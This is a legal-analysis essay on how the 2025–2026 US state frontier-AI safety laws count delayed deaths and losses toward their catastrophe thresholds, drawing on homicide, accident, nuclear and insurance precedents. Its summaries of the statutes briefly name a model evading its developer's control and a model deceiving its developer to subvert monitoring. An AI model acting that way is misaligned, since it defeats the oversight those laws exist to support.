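# When delayed harm counts toward the catastrophe thresholds in AI law

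## What the AI statutes count, and the dates they leave out

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on the safety of the most capable AI systems. The laws mostly require disclosure by the companies that train these systems, which must publish how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe and report certain dangerous events to the state. They apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

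The laws also set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This is easy to apply to an explosion, which kills most of its victims within days. For an epidemic that lasts three years, or a chemical that causes cancer two decades after people drink it, someone has to decide how long to keep counting. None of the three legislatures set a counting window, a period within which a death, injury or loss must occur to count toward the threshold.

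### The shared definition

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that rewrote it to resemble California's law. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

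The key term is "catastrophic risk". In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) it means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
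- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk: risks from information already public in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and risks of harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The amended New York text (New York State Assembly, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat all of this almost word for word, so any problem with the Californian definition affects all three states.

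The threshold covers "the death of, or serious injury to," more than 50 people. The natural reading pools deaths and injuries, so 30 dead and 21 seriously hurt would be enough, though a stricter reader could require 51 of one or the other. If the count is pooled, a person who falls seriously ill in one year and dies five years later counts once, from the onset of the illness. For most slow diseases, the count would then pass 50 well before the fifty-first death. The definitions leave open how bad an injury must be to count as "serious."

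### No end date for the count

SB 53 sets time limits for disclosure and record-keeping, but none of them concerns when deaths or property damage occur. It gives a large developer 30 days to publish a changed safety framework, calls for summaries of internal risk assessments every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years. The New York and Illinois texts contain the same periods.

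The harm must *arise from* a "single incident", which limits the source of the harm but not when it occurs. For example, a ten-minute release of poison can cause deaths for forty years. The phrase is still the wording most likely to be read as a time limit, because "incident" suggests something short. A court could decide that some deaths come too late to belong to the incident, though it would have to base that cutoff on something other than the definition. How far related events merge into one incident is also unsettled, but that question concerns slow causes more than slow effects.

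The word "foreseeable" narrows the definition of catastrophic risk more than "single incident" does. Suppose a compound causes a disease that nobody could have predicted when the developer released the model. Even if two hundred people died of it, there would be a good argument that no catastrophic risk existed in the statutory sense, whenever the deaths occurred, because the definition covers only foreseeable risks. Harms that take a long time to appear also tend to be hard to foresee, so in practice the word may exclude a fair number of latent harms that would otherwise count because the definition sets no time limit.

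Regulators might be able to add a time window later. New York looks the most promising because the new office that will run the RAISE Act has a general power to make rules under it. The prospects look worse in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, describes a yearly review in which the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". In Illinois, the agency in charge must report every year from 2029 and may recommend changes to the law, but its recommendations are not binding.

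For now, then, the plain reading is that a death counts whenever it comes, provided someone can trace it to the incident.

### The dates of a slow harm

The next problem, without a time window, is that a slow harm has many dates, which can be far apart. In an invented case, a frontier model gives a poisoner expert-level help in making a toxic compound, and the poisoner puts it into a town's reservoir.

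| Date | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The model gives the help | January 2027 |
| Release or exposure | The compound enters the water and people drink it | June 2027 |
| First injury | The first victim develops a detectable disease | 2031 |
| Diagnosis | A doctor identifies that disease | 2032 |
| Death | The first victim dies | 2034 |
| Knowledge of the cause | Investigators link the disease to the compound | 2036 |
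| Crossing date | The 51st person falls seriously ill | 2039 |

The latency of the disease is the gap between exposure and the first detectable injury, which is four years here. Each of the 51 victims has a separate date of injury, of diagnosis and, unless they survive, of death. The crossing date applies to the event as a whole. It is the day the count first exceeds the threshold under a given counting rule, so it depends on the rule. If a victim counts only from diagnosis, the crossing date in the example is delayed until about 2040. If the legislature had set a ten-year window starting at the release, the window would close in June 2037 and the event would never cross the threshold.

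The order of the dates can also vary. A terrorist group may announce an attack, so that people know the cause before anyone falls ill. Or the count may pass 50 while doctors are still treating scattered cases of an unexplained disease, and people can only work out later when it did.

Accrual is the moment a legal claim becomes complete and its limitation period, the time allowed for filing it, starts to run. Several of the dates in the table could in principle mark accrual, and for a slow harm the choice between them can decide whether someone can still file a claim.

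All three AI statutes require incident reports to include "the date of the critical safety incident", in the singular. For the poisoned reservoir, at least three dates are defensible (the help, the release, and the crossing date), and they span twelve years.

### Past harm and the word "materialization"

A developer assessing catastrophic risk before releasing a model forecasts the harm the model might contribute to. The statutes' lack of a time window for counting deaths matters little at this stage, because a foreseeable death counts whenever it would occur.

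Harm that has already happened enters the statutes through a different term, the "critical safety incident", which is what developers have to report. The three states list the same four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), or tampering with them or copying them out, if anyone dies or suffers a physical injury as a result;
2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
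3. any loss of control over a frontier model, if it kills or physically injures someone;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weight theft and loss of control need only one victim, and the injury need not be serious. Deception needs no victim and is tied to the number 50 only by a forecast, because the deception must show that the risk of passing the threshold has materially grown. "Materialization" is the only kind of incident that ties harm already done to the threshold, and the only one in which property damage can take the place of a death or an injury. The same poisoned reservoir can therefore be classified differently depending on how the poisoner got access to the model. If the poisoner used a stolen copy, and the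 theft led to the poisoning, the first illness in 2031 would complete a critical safety incident. If the poisoner used an ordinary paid account, the poisoning would count only if it qualified as materialization.

Unfortunately the second kind has two plausible readings.

On the count reading, a catastrophic risk is the risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and a risk materializes when the thing risked happens. So no such incident occurs until the count passes the threshold, which in the reservoir case is in 2039.

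On the event reading, the risk materializes when the dangerous event happens, for example when a model helps someone release a weapon that could foreseeably kill hundreds. Any resulting harm is then enough, including a single illness. In the reservoir case, the risk materializes in 2031.

The definition supports the count reading. If a bank assesses the risk of losing more than $1 billion on a loan and then loses $10 million, few people would say the assessed risk had materialized. The neighboring items also support this reading, because legislators wrote "death or bodily injury" where they wanted one injury to suffice, and they did not use that phrase here.

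The grammar of the phrase favors the event reading. The text refers to harm "resulting from" the materialization, which suggests that the materialization comes first and the harm follows. On the count reading, the two are the same thing, and the phrase comes close to "harm resulting from harm".

The purpose of the reporting system supports the same reading. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the aim was a system in which potential harms are "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes", which is hard to reconcile with a duty that begins at the fifty-first casualty. The committee's example of a critical incident was "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". This example goes beyond even the event reading, since an unused weapon has not yet harmed anyone, but it suggests that the committee was not thinking of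 a casualty count.

According to the same analysis, amendments had narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This is weak evidence for the count reading, because the remark bears on weight theft and tells us almost nothing about the second kind of incident. The July version of the bill required no injury for weight theft. The amendment added that requirement but left the words about materialization unchanged.

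The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, defined a safety incident partly as "a known incidence of critical harm", with critical harm meaning 100 or more people killed or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage. This wording explicitly adopted the count reading, and a separate list covered warning signs such as stolen weights. The 2026 amendment dropped this language, probably because the state replaced the whole article to bring it closer to California's and adopted the Californian phrase in the process. It is possible, but less likely, that New York gave up the count reading on purpose.

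The count reading fits the definition better, but the event reading fits the purpose of reporting. The three texts don't settle which is correct. A cautious developer would probably follow the event reading, since an unnecessary report is a small burden. A developer accused of reporting too late would have a respectable defense in the count reading.

The event reading doesn't solve the window problem either. Instead of counting the harm, someone has to judge whether the event could have passed the threshold, and whether it could have done so within a year is a different test from whether it could have done so eventually. The two tests give the same answer for a fast poison but may give different answers for a carcinogen.

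### How the text came to say "single incident"

The definition's wording on which harms count together has changed several times, and earlier drafts would have treated some drawn-out harms differently. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced the first version in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Newsom vetoed. That bill used the term "critical harm", which included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the monetary threshold as $500 million in damage "from related incidents", so losses from several linked attacks could be added together.

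Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, kept some of that breadth. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), records a definition in which harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 people. By September, the definition covered only a single incident, and the threshold was more than 50 people.

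| Text | People dead or seriously hurt | Damage | Grouping words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "mass casualties" | $500 million or more | "related incidents", in Mowshowitz's summary |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | none |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | "single incident" |

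The September analysis lists the ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. The list includes "narrowing and refining various definitions" but gives no reason for dropping the references to a scheme and a course of conduct. The deleted words covered drawn-out *conduct*, so their removal seems too weak a basis for inferring that the legislature meant to exclude drawn-out harm. If a poisoner dosed a reservoir every month for two years with a model's help each time, the July text would have treated the doses as one scheme. Under the enacted text, a developer can argue that there were 24 incidents, none with more than 50 victims. A single dose whose victims fall ill over two decades was one incident under the July text and still is, and it now needs fewer victims to cross the threshold.

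New York changed its definition more than California did. The original did not specify which harms could be counted together, so one total could arguably have included separate harms that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". The amendment added the single-incident requirement and lowered the threshold at the same time.

None of the definitions in this history set a period within which harm must occur to count. Legislators argued over the number of people, the amount of money and the number of events, but they do not seem to have discussed a time limit.

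### A bill that would have turned the threshold around

Under the enacted statutes, crossing the threshold can create a duty to report, with penalties for failing to do so. A developer would therefore ordinarily prefer a short window for counting harm. A rival bill in Illinois shows that this preference depends on what the threshold is for.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (not the similarly named act that passed), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". These were the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights, caused either by a weapon of the same four types or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The protection applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly,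 and had either published a safety protocol and a transparency report or met the publication requirements another way, such as by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union safety requirements. OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, and experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

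They appear to have been right. The Illinois General Assembly's page *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times. The last recorded action was on May 22, 2026, when the Senate returned the bill to Assignments, the committee where it had started in February. Pritzker signed SB 315 six weeks later.

If the bill had passed, it would have reversed each side's interest in the count. A developer could have claimed the protection only if there were at least 100 victims; with 99, it would have faced ordinary liability law. The bill did not limit the count to a single incident or set a period for counting, so a developer sued over a slow disease would have had good reason to keep the count open for decades and include as many sick people as possible. The victims' lawyers would have argued for an early cutoff and strict proof of each case.

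Suppose the first people to fall ill sue in 2033 and the hundredth victim falls ill in 2041. Under the bill, the harm would not yet be a "critical harm" when the first cases came to court, but would become one eight years later. The bill had no provision for lawsuits still pending then, or for damages the developer had already paid.

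## Rules that stop counting deaths after a fixed time

A legislature could close the gap with a one-line rule that counts only deaths within a fixed period after a named event. Such a closed counting window is easy to apply because it only requires comparing two dates. Criminal courts used one for centuries, and accident statistics, American nuclear law and reinsurance contracts still do. The windows differ in which event starts them and in how much harm occurs after they end.

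### A year and a day

At common law, a court could not convict anyone of homicide unless the victim died within a year and a day of the injury. The Hong Kong Law Reform Commission's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* lists the offenses the rule covered: murder, manslaughter, infanticide, and aiding and abetting suicide. If the victim died later, the law presumed that something other than the injury had caused the death, and no evidence, medical or otherwise, could rebut that presumption.

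Quimbee's *Rogers v. Tennessee* gives the usual explanation for the year-and-a-day rule, which is that courts doubted medicine could prove the cause of a delayed death. If a man was stabbed one spring and died of a fever the next, nobody could reliably tell whether the wound had killed him. This explains why courts set a limit, but not why they chose a year and a day. English law used the same period for other deadlines, so the length probably came more from legal habit than from any study of how long wounds take to kill.

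Medicine then undermined the rule in two ways, according to a paper of Jersey's States Assembly. Doctors became able to link an old injury to a death more accurately and to keep badly injured people alive for long periods. Increasingly, the deaths the rule missed were those of patients whom hospitals had kept alive past the deadline. In Gibraltar, three men stood trial for murder over an assault in 2008, but the judge ordered not-guilty verdicts on the murder count after their lawyers pointed out that the victim had outlived the period (*In re Att.-Gen.'s Ref. (No. 1 of 2013)*, Gibraltar Court of Appeal, 2013). A fixed cutoff also gives people a reason to care about the date of a death. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which ended the rule there in 2003, worried that families would have to choose between withdrawing life support and letting an attacker escape a murder charge.

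England abolished the rule in the Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996, but prosecutors still need the Attorney General's consent if more than three years separate the injury from the death, or if the defendant already has a conviction for an offense connected with the death. A minister told the House of Lords that abolition would mean difficult decisions for prosecutors in some cases (Hansard, 1995). The three-year mark requires a senior official to review late deaths rather than excluding them. This seems to suit slow harm better than a bar, provided there are few enough cases to review individually.

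Tennessee's courts abolished the year-and-a-day rule in a case already before them. Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery, who died some 15 months later, and a jury convicted Rogers of second-degree murder. In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), Rogers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the state could not abolish the rule and apply the change to an earlier stabbing. He lost five to four, and the majority called the abolition "a routine exercise of common law decisionmaking". A defendant therefore can't always rely on a time limit that judges created, though it would be harder for a court to remove one that a legislature had written into a statute.

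Ireland's abolition of the year-and-a-day rule is the closest of these to the problem of latent disease. The Irish Times' *Hepatitis C tribunal prompts law change* reported the government's plan, which followed an inquiry into contaminated blood products. Hepatitis C can take decades to kill, so nearly every death it causes would have come too late to count under the old rule. But the Irish Statute Book's *Abolition of "year and a day" rule* keeps that rule where the last harmful act came before the new law passed. Later deaths from 1970s infections, the ones most likely to be killing people by then, therefore stayed outside the law of homicide.

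### Thirty days for crashes and workplace accidents

Three sets of accident rules use a much shorter window. They are used mostly for statistics and inspection, so the consequences when a death falls outside the window are milder than an acquittal.

| Rule | Window opens | What happens to a death on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| International standard for road statistics | The crash | The victim stays in the figures as an injury |
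| Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the aviation treaty run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The date of the accident | The victim stays in the figures as a serious injury |
| 29 CFR 1904.39, the US rule on reporting workplace deaths | The work-related incident | The employer need not report the death to the safety regulator, but must still record it if the employer keeps injury records |

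Road and aviation statistics use a 30-day limit mainly so that countries' figures can be compared. If one country stops counting at 24 hours and its neighbor at a month, the neighbor's roads look more dangerous than they are. To estimate a 30-day count, statisticians add about 30% to a 24-hour count and about 8% to a one-week count. A full-year count is only about 3% higher than a 30-day count, so a month captures nearly all crash deaths.

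The workplace rule has a different job. An employer must report a death within eight hours of learning of it, so that inspectors can reach the site while the evidence is fresh, and a death two months after a fall gives them much less to inspect. The same window is nearly useless for occupational disease. The United States records roughly 5,000 fatal work injuries a year, while estimates of deaths from occupational disease usually come out around 50,000 or more. Hardly any of those follow within 30 days of an identifiable incident. (Britain's 28-day limit for Covid deaths started from a positive test, which creates separate problems.)

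For the AI statutes, the table's entries for road and air victims matter more than the 30-day limit. If deaths and injuries are counted together, a time limit on deaths alone would barely change the total after an explosion, because the victims are injured on the first day. A time limit substantially lowers the total only when victims have no detectable injury by the time it ends, as is normal with a carcinogen.

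### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

The closest American precedent for a catastrophe threshold is the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" in the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that set up private insurance and government money to pay for nuclear accidents. In 1966 Congress decided that after an accident bad enough to qualify, victims should not have to prove negligence. Operators and insurers agree in advance to waive the defense that they were not negligent, along with several others. Victims still have to prove their injury, its cause and the amount of their loss.

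Insurers feared that the waivers would bring nuisance suits over minor leaks, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (1979). Congress responded by setting a threshold, so the waivers apply only if the regulator finds that an extraordinary nuclear occurrence took place, and no court can review that finding. Operators therefore want the count to stay below the threshold, as AI developers ordinarily would.

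The regulator applies two criteria in order, which eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, the government's online text of the rule, sets out in full.

Criterion I requires a substantial release of radiation. It is met if someone offsite received, or could have received, a dose above a listed level, such as 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose; a chest CT scan gives about 0.7 rem.) It is also met if offsite property was contaminated above listed levels, over at least 100 square meters when the material came from the plant itself.

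Criterion II asks whether the damage was substantial. Any one of these findings is enough:

- five or more people offsite died or went to the hospital within 30 days of the event, with objective clinical evidence of physical injury from exposure;
- one person has suffered or will probably suffer at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together at least $5 million;
- at least 50 people have each suffered or will probably suffer $5,000 or more, with a total of at least $1 million.

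The time limit applies only to the count of people harmed. Under the dollar tests, the regulator can already count a loss that will probably occur in ten years, but a cancer that will probably appear in ten years doesn't add to the count of people. Its medical bills don't count toward the dollar tests either, because the rule bases "damage" on property losses and the cost of protective measures such as evacuation.

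The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, explained its choices in the Federal Register (1968). It first proposed a threshold of ten people, which it considered large enough to exclude nuisance suits and small enough to include any accident "of real moment". The final rule, published there that October, lowered the number to five. The commission chose 30 days because it believed, based on the best medical evidence it had, that if no objective signs of injury appeared by then, there was "little likelihood of eventual latent results of a substantial nature".

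This account is reasonable for acute radiation sickness, which puts its victims in the hospital within weeks, but wrong for cancer. A dose too small to make anyone visibly ill can raise the risk of leukemia a few years later and of solid tumors after a decade or more. Across a large population, that can mean many deaths even if no one is in the hospital on day 30.

In the same 1968 proposal, the commission acknowledged the "occasional phenomenon of delayed manifestation" of injury and dealt with it in the rules for individual claims. After a qualifying accident, defendants would waive any limitation defense against a victim who sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause, up to ten years after the accident. By 1979 the outer limit was 20 years. The regulator could therefore stop the threshold count after a month and still allow late claims in court. But the longer filing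 period applied only if the accident had qualified under the threshold count. An accident that produced only latent cancers and little property damage would never qualify, so the victims who most needed the longer period would not get it.

Under the rule, an event can consist of "one or more related happenings," but the rule does not specify whether the 30 days run from the first happening or the last.

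### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

The best-known test of the rule came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It was the most serious accident at a licensed American plant up to that time, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, determined in April 1980 that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

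The accident did not meet Criterion I. The largest dose any real person received was probably about 75 millirem, less than one two-hundredth of the 20-rem level. The commission's staff also calculated doses for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest, and even those were mostly about a tenth of the required level. Since both criteria had to be met, the commission made no finding on Criterion II, and said a finding would have been almost impossible to reach. Claims for mental suffering, lost business and lower house prices were hard to quantify, and it was unclear whether Congress had meant such losses to count if no substantial release had caused them.

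To add up the doses, the commission also had to decide how long the accident lasted. It accepted the staff's dates, March 28 to May 9, when releases fell back to normal operating levels, and treated any later release during the cleanup as a separate incident. Lawyers for local residents argued that a negative finding was premature while more releases were possible. The commission disagreed strongly, because Congress had wanted a quick answer and the cleanup could take years. The dates show that it matters in practice whether a thirty-day limit runs from the start or the end of an accident. Counted from the start, the thirty days ended on April 27, before the releases were over, and counted from the end, they ran to June 8.

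Speed was supposed to be the main advantage. The 1968 proposal gave the regulator 90 days to decide, so that neither side would wait indefinitely, and a positive finding was expected to take much less time. The final rule started the 90 days from a published notice and allowed extensions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its notice in July 1979. In February 1980 its *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980) moved the deadline to March 14, and a second notice moved it to April 18. The decision came more than a year after the accident. The counting of casualties had a fixed end point, but working out the doses was slow.

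Early estimates of the financial losses also proved unreliable. In July 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff thought the insurers' voluntary payments were unlikely to reach $5 million, though a full assessment of evacuation losses might. By 2000, payments for damages and expenses had passed $70 million, most of it attributable to evacuation, according to the commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). Nobody had reported a death or injury due to the accident. The commission concluded that any future accident would meet the dollar tests before the casualty test, so it would very rarely have to rely on the casualty test alone. This is probably right for reactor accidents, because people evacuate, but it would be less true of a poison that nobody noticed.

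The commission acknowledged that Congress had been thinking of a large, sudden release, and that Three Mile Island suggested a slower accident could also be catastrophic. In 1985 it proposed three alternative tests, one of which would have replaced the casualty test with a calculated collective dose (the sum of everyone's individual doses) of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles. By a common rule of thumb, that much radiation would eventually cause about 50 fatal cancers, although experts dispute such estimates when the individual doses are tiny. Because this test measures exposure rather than deaths, a regulator could apply it within weeks and still account for deaths decades away. But it requires a known relationship between dose and death, which decades of research have established for radiation but which wouldn't exist for a newly designed toxin.

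In 2000 the commission withdrew all three alternatives, partly because two would have lowered the dose level in Criterion I to 5 rem, too little to make people sick, and the third would have merged two tests that Congress had kept separate. The same notice rejected a petition that the advocacy group Public Citizen had filed in July 1979. The group said in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that it had been trying to help people harmed by the meltdown.

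### Hours clauses

Reinsurers, who insure insurance companies, need to know where one catastrophe ends and the next begins, because a typical catastrophe contract pays only the part of an insurer's losses from a single event that exceeds a fixed amount. An hours clause defines the event by time. In a common form, one "loss occurrence" covers losses within 72 consecutive hours for a windstorm or earthquake, and within 168 hours for most other perils, including floods. These periods roughly match how long the perils last, since a storm usually passes in three days and a flood may take a week to rise and spread.

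Unlike the other windows, this one starts when the insurer chooses, as long as that isn't before its first loss. The insurer may also divide a longer catastrophe into several periods that don't overlap. Suppose a ten-day flood costs an insurer $40 million in the first three days and $200 million in the next seven, and the reinsurer pays losses above $100 million per event. The insurer will start the window on day four and recover $100 million. If the whole flood counted as one event, the insurer would recover $140 million.

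A statute could apply its $1 billion test to a moving window, so that the threshold is met if any 168-hour period contains that much damage. This test would give a quick answer and be fairly hard to manipulate. But an infrastructure failure that caused $20 million in damage a week for two years would never meet the threshold, even though the total would exceed $2 billion.

English nurseries that closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic went on losing income for months, and a reinsurer argued that it owed nothing for income lost after a 168-hour window ended. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2024. It held that each nursery's loss occurred when the nursery closed, which was within the window, so the income lost later counted as part of that loss. Applied to casualties, this reading would count everyone who fell ill within the window, however long they took to die, but would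 exclude anyone who fell ill after it ended.

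## How insurance law dates an injury that develops over years

The Court of Appeal could assign all of a nursery's lost income to the day the nursery closed. Asbestos disease has no single date of injury because workers breathe in fibers for years, the fibers slowly scar their lungs, and symptoms may take another twenty years to appear. American courts still had to date these injuries because manufacturers had bought their liability insurance a year or a few years at a time, often from a series of companies, and each policy paid only for injuries that occurred during its term.

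A lot of money depended on the answer. Between eight and eleven million American workers had come into contact with asbestos since the Second World War began, and by the early 1980s about 20,000 lawsuits were pending, according to *Asbestos Litigation*. A 1973 appeals decision, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, had let a sick worker recover full damages from any manufacturer whose asbestos contributed to the disease.

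The manufacturers turned to their comprehensive general liability policies, which used much the same wording across the industry. The insurer promised to pay damages that the manufacturer owed for "bodily injury, sickness or disease" during the policy period. The injury had to result from an "occurrence". The industry's standard form adopted that term in 1966, and it covered harmful exposure to conditions as well as sudden accidents. One of the drafters said at the time that more than one policy might pay for a cumulative injury. But the form did not specify at what stage a slow disease counts as having occurred.

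### One worker, four triggers

The event that must happen during a policy period for that policy to respond is called the trigger. Suppose a worker breathes asbestos from the start of 1970 to the end of 1975. A doctor diagnoses asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1995, as soon as it is detectable, and the worker dies of it in 1997. If every policy runs for a calendar year, the four triggers that courts developed give these results:

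| Trigger | What has to happen in the policy year | Policy years that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The worker breathes in fibers | 1970 to 1975 |
| Manifestation | The disease becomes detectable | 1995 |
| Continuous | Any stage from first exposure to manifestation | 1970 to 1995 |
| Injury-in-fact | The worker has a real injury, which may be proved later | 1983 to 1995, if the evidence puts the first real injury in 1983 |

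The death in 1997 does not change any row, because the standard wording covered an injury "including death at any time resulting therefrom". A death therefore belonged to the year of the injury that caused it, however long the victim survived.

### The exposure trigger

Forty-Eight Insulations made asbestos products from 1923 to 1970 and had no outside liability insurance before 1955. Five insurers then covered it in turn. By the summer of 1979 it faced more than 1,370 lawsuits, and the insurers disagreed about which of them had to pay. The Sixth Circuit settled the dispute in *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980).

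All sides accepted that asbestos damages lung tissue shortly after a person first inhales it, and that each further deposit adds a little more scarring. They disagreed about whether this early damage counted as an injury. Dr. George Wright, one of the medical witnesses, said that was "a judgment call". A tissue specialist would see disease from the beginning, while a physician might wait for an abnormal X-ray or symptoms before calling it disease.

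The judges considered holding a hearing in each case to find when the fibers had overwhelmed the lungs' defenses, which may have been the most accurate method. None of the parties wanted this. There were thousands of cases, and doctors could hardly ever tell afterward when scarring had turned into disease.

The court chose the exposure rule instead. The policies defined bodily injury to include injury as well as disease, and scarred tissue is an injury in the ordinary medical sense. The manufacturer was also liable for failing to warn workers while they were breathing the fibers, and the judges thought a buyer of liability insurance would expect it to match the liability. Courts also read unclear insurance wording in favor of the policyholder. A manifestation rule would have left the company with almost no insurance, because insurers were unlikely to sell it cover for the years when the diseases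 would appear.

The insurers had a good counterargument from cases about limitation periods, in which most courts treated a disease as occurring when it appeared. The Sixth Circuit replied that a late date helps the victim in those cases by keeping the claim alive, but in a coverage dispute it would take away insurance that the manufacturer had paid for. The court saw no reason why identical words had to mean the same thing in both settings. It also wrote, "There is no truly satisfactory solution we can make."

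Under this rule an insurer could escape responsibility for a particular year by proving that the worker had no contact with the company's asbestos that year, or had worn an effective respirator. (Some later descriptions of the exposure trigger are broader and include every policy from the first exposure onward.)

### The manifestation trigger

Two years later, in *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, interpreted nearly the same words the opposite way. It emphasized that exposure had to *result* in bodily injury during the policy period. It therefore treated exposure and injury as separate events, and only the injury had to fall within the policy's dates.

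The judges also drew a different conclusion from the medical evidence. An inhaled fiber has to get past the body's defenses before it can cause scarring, and most scarring never becomes a disease. One expert testified that more than 90% of city dwellers have some asbestos-related scarring. If a tiny scar counted as an injury, nearly everyone in a city would be injured, and the judges didn't think people used the word that way. They added that the exposure theory fit mesothelioma and lung cancer even less well, since those diseases apparently don't build up gradually as asbestosis does.

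The trial judge had dated each case from the actual diagnosis or the death, because those dates are easy to prove. The First Circuit changed this to the date when the disease became "reasonably capable of medical diagnosis", which is more principled but has to be reconstructed. If an X-ray would have revealed the example worker's asbestosis in 1992, the 1992 policy would cover it, even if the worker avoided doctors until 1995.

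Eagle-Picher had no cover for asbestos claims until 1968, after most of the harmful exposure had taken place, so a rule favoring policyholders also supported a late date of injury. In 1972, the company and its main insurer had agreed to handle asbestosis claims according to when the disease manifested.

Commentators disagreed about the decision. Layton, in *Manifestation*, called the court's theory the least defensible and argued that the court had misapplied the medical evidence and the principles of contract interpretation. *The Insurance Problem in Asbestosis Litigation*, a student note in the St. John's Law Review, supported the theory.

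### The continuous trigger

Keene Corporation made asbestos insulation from 1948 to 1972 and was a defendant in more than 6,000 lawsuits. In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit considered each trigger on its own and found that either one would leave a gap in coverage.

If only exposure triggered coverage, a company that bought its first policy in 1980 would have no insurance for a disease that appeared in 1985 but began with exposure in 1965, even though it couldn't have known about the disease when it bought the policy. Counting only manifestation would create a different problem. By about 1976 the danger of asbestos was widely known, and insurers stopped selling adequate cover for it, so they would have avoided covering thousands of cases that were already developing in people's lungs.

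The court thought that Keene had bought protection against liabilities it could not have known about, and that either gap in coverage would deny it that protection. It therefore held that every policy in force at any stage of the disease applied: while the worker was inhaling fibers, while the fibers sat in the lungs, or when the illness appeared.

The D.C. Circuit had evidence of gradual scarring in the years between inhalation and disease, but it said in a footnote that it would have counted those years even if nobody knew of any change in the cells. So the continuous trigger, at least in this version, is mainly a theory about what a policyholder paid for. Judge Patricia Wald, who wrote separately, agreed with defining injury to span the whole period but gave more weight to the medical process.

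The California Supreme Court adopted the continuous trigger in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Ins. Co.* (1995). Montrose had made the pesticide DDT, and between 1968 and 1972 it sent chemical waste to the Stringfellow acid pits, a disposal site. Admiral, which first insured Montrose in October 1982, argued that all the damage came from a single occurrence before its policies began, and that later contamination was only a consequence of it.

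The California Supreme Court rejected this and held that the cause could come before the policy, because the wording required only that injury or damage happen during the policy period. Damage that continued through several policy periods was potentially covered by the policy for each one. The D.C. Circuit had found the standard wording ambiguous and relied on Keene's expectations, while the California judges considered the wording clear. They also said the continuous period runs past manifestation if the injury keeps getting worse, which in the worker's case could include 1996 and 1997.

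Six weeks before the first Admiral policy started, the federal Environmental Protection Agency told Montrose that the company might have to pay for work at Stringfellow. The court held that the warning didn't make the loss uninsurable, because Montrose's legal liability was still uncertain.

### The injury-in-fact trigger

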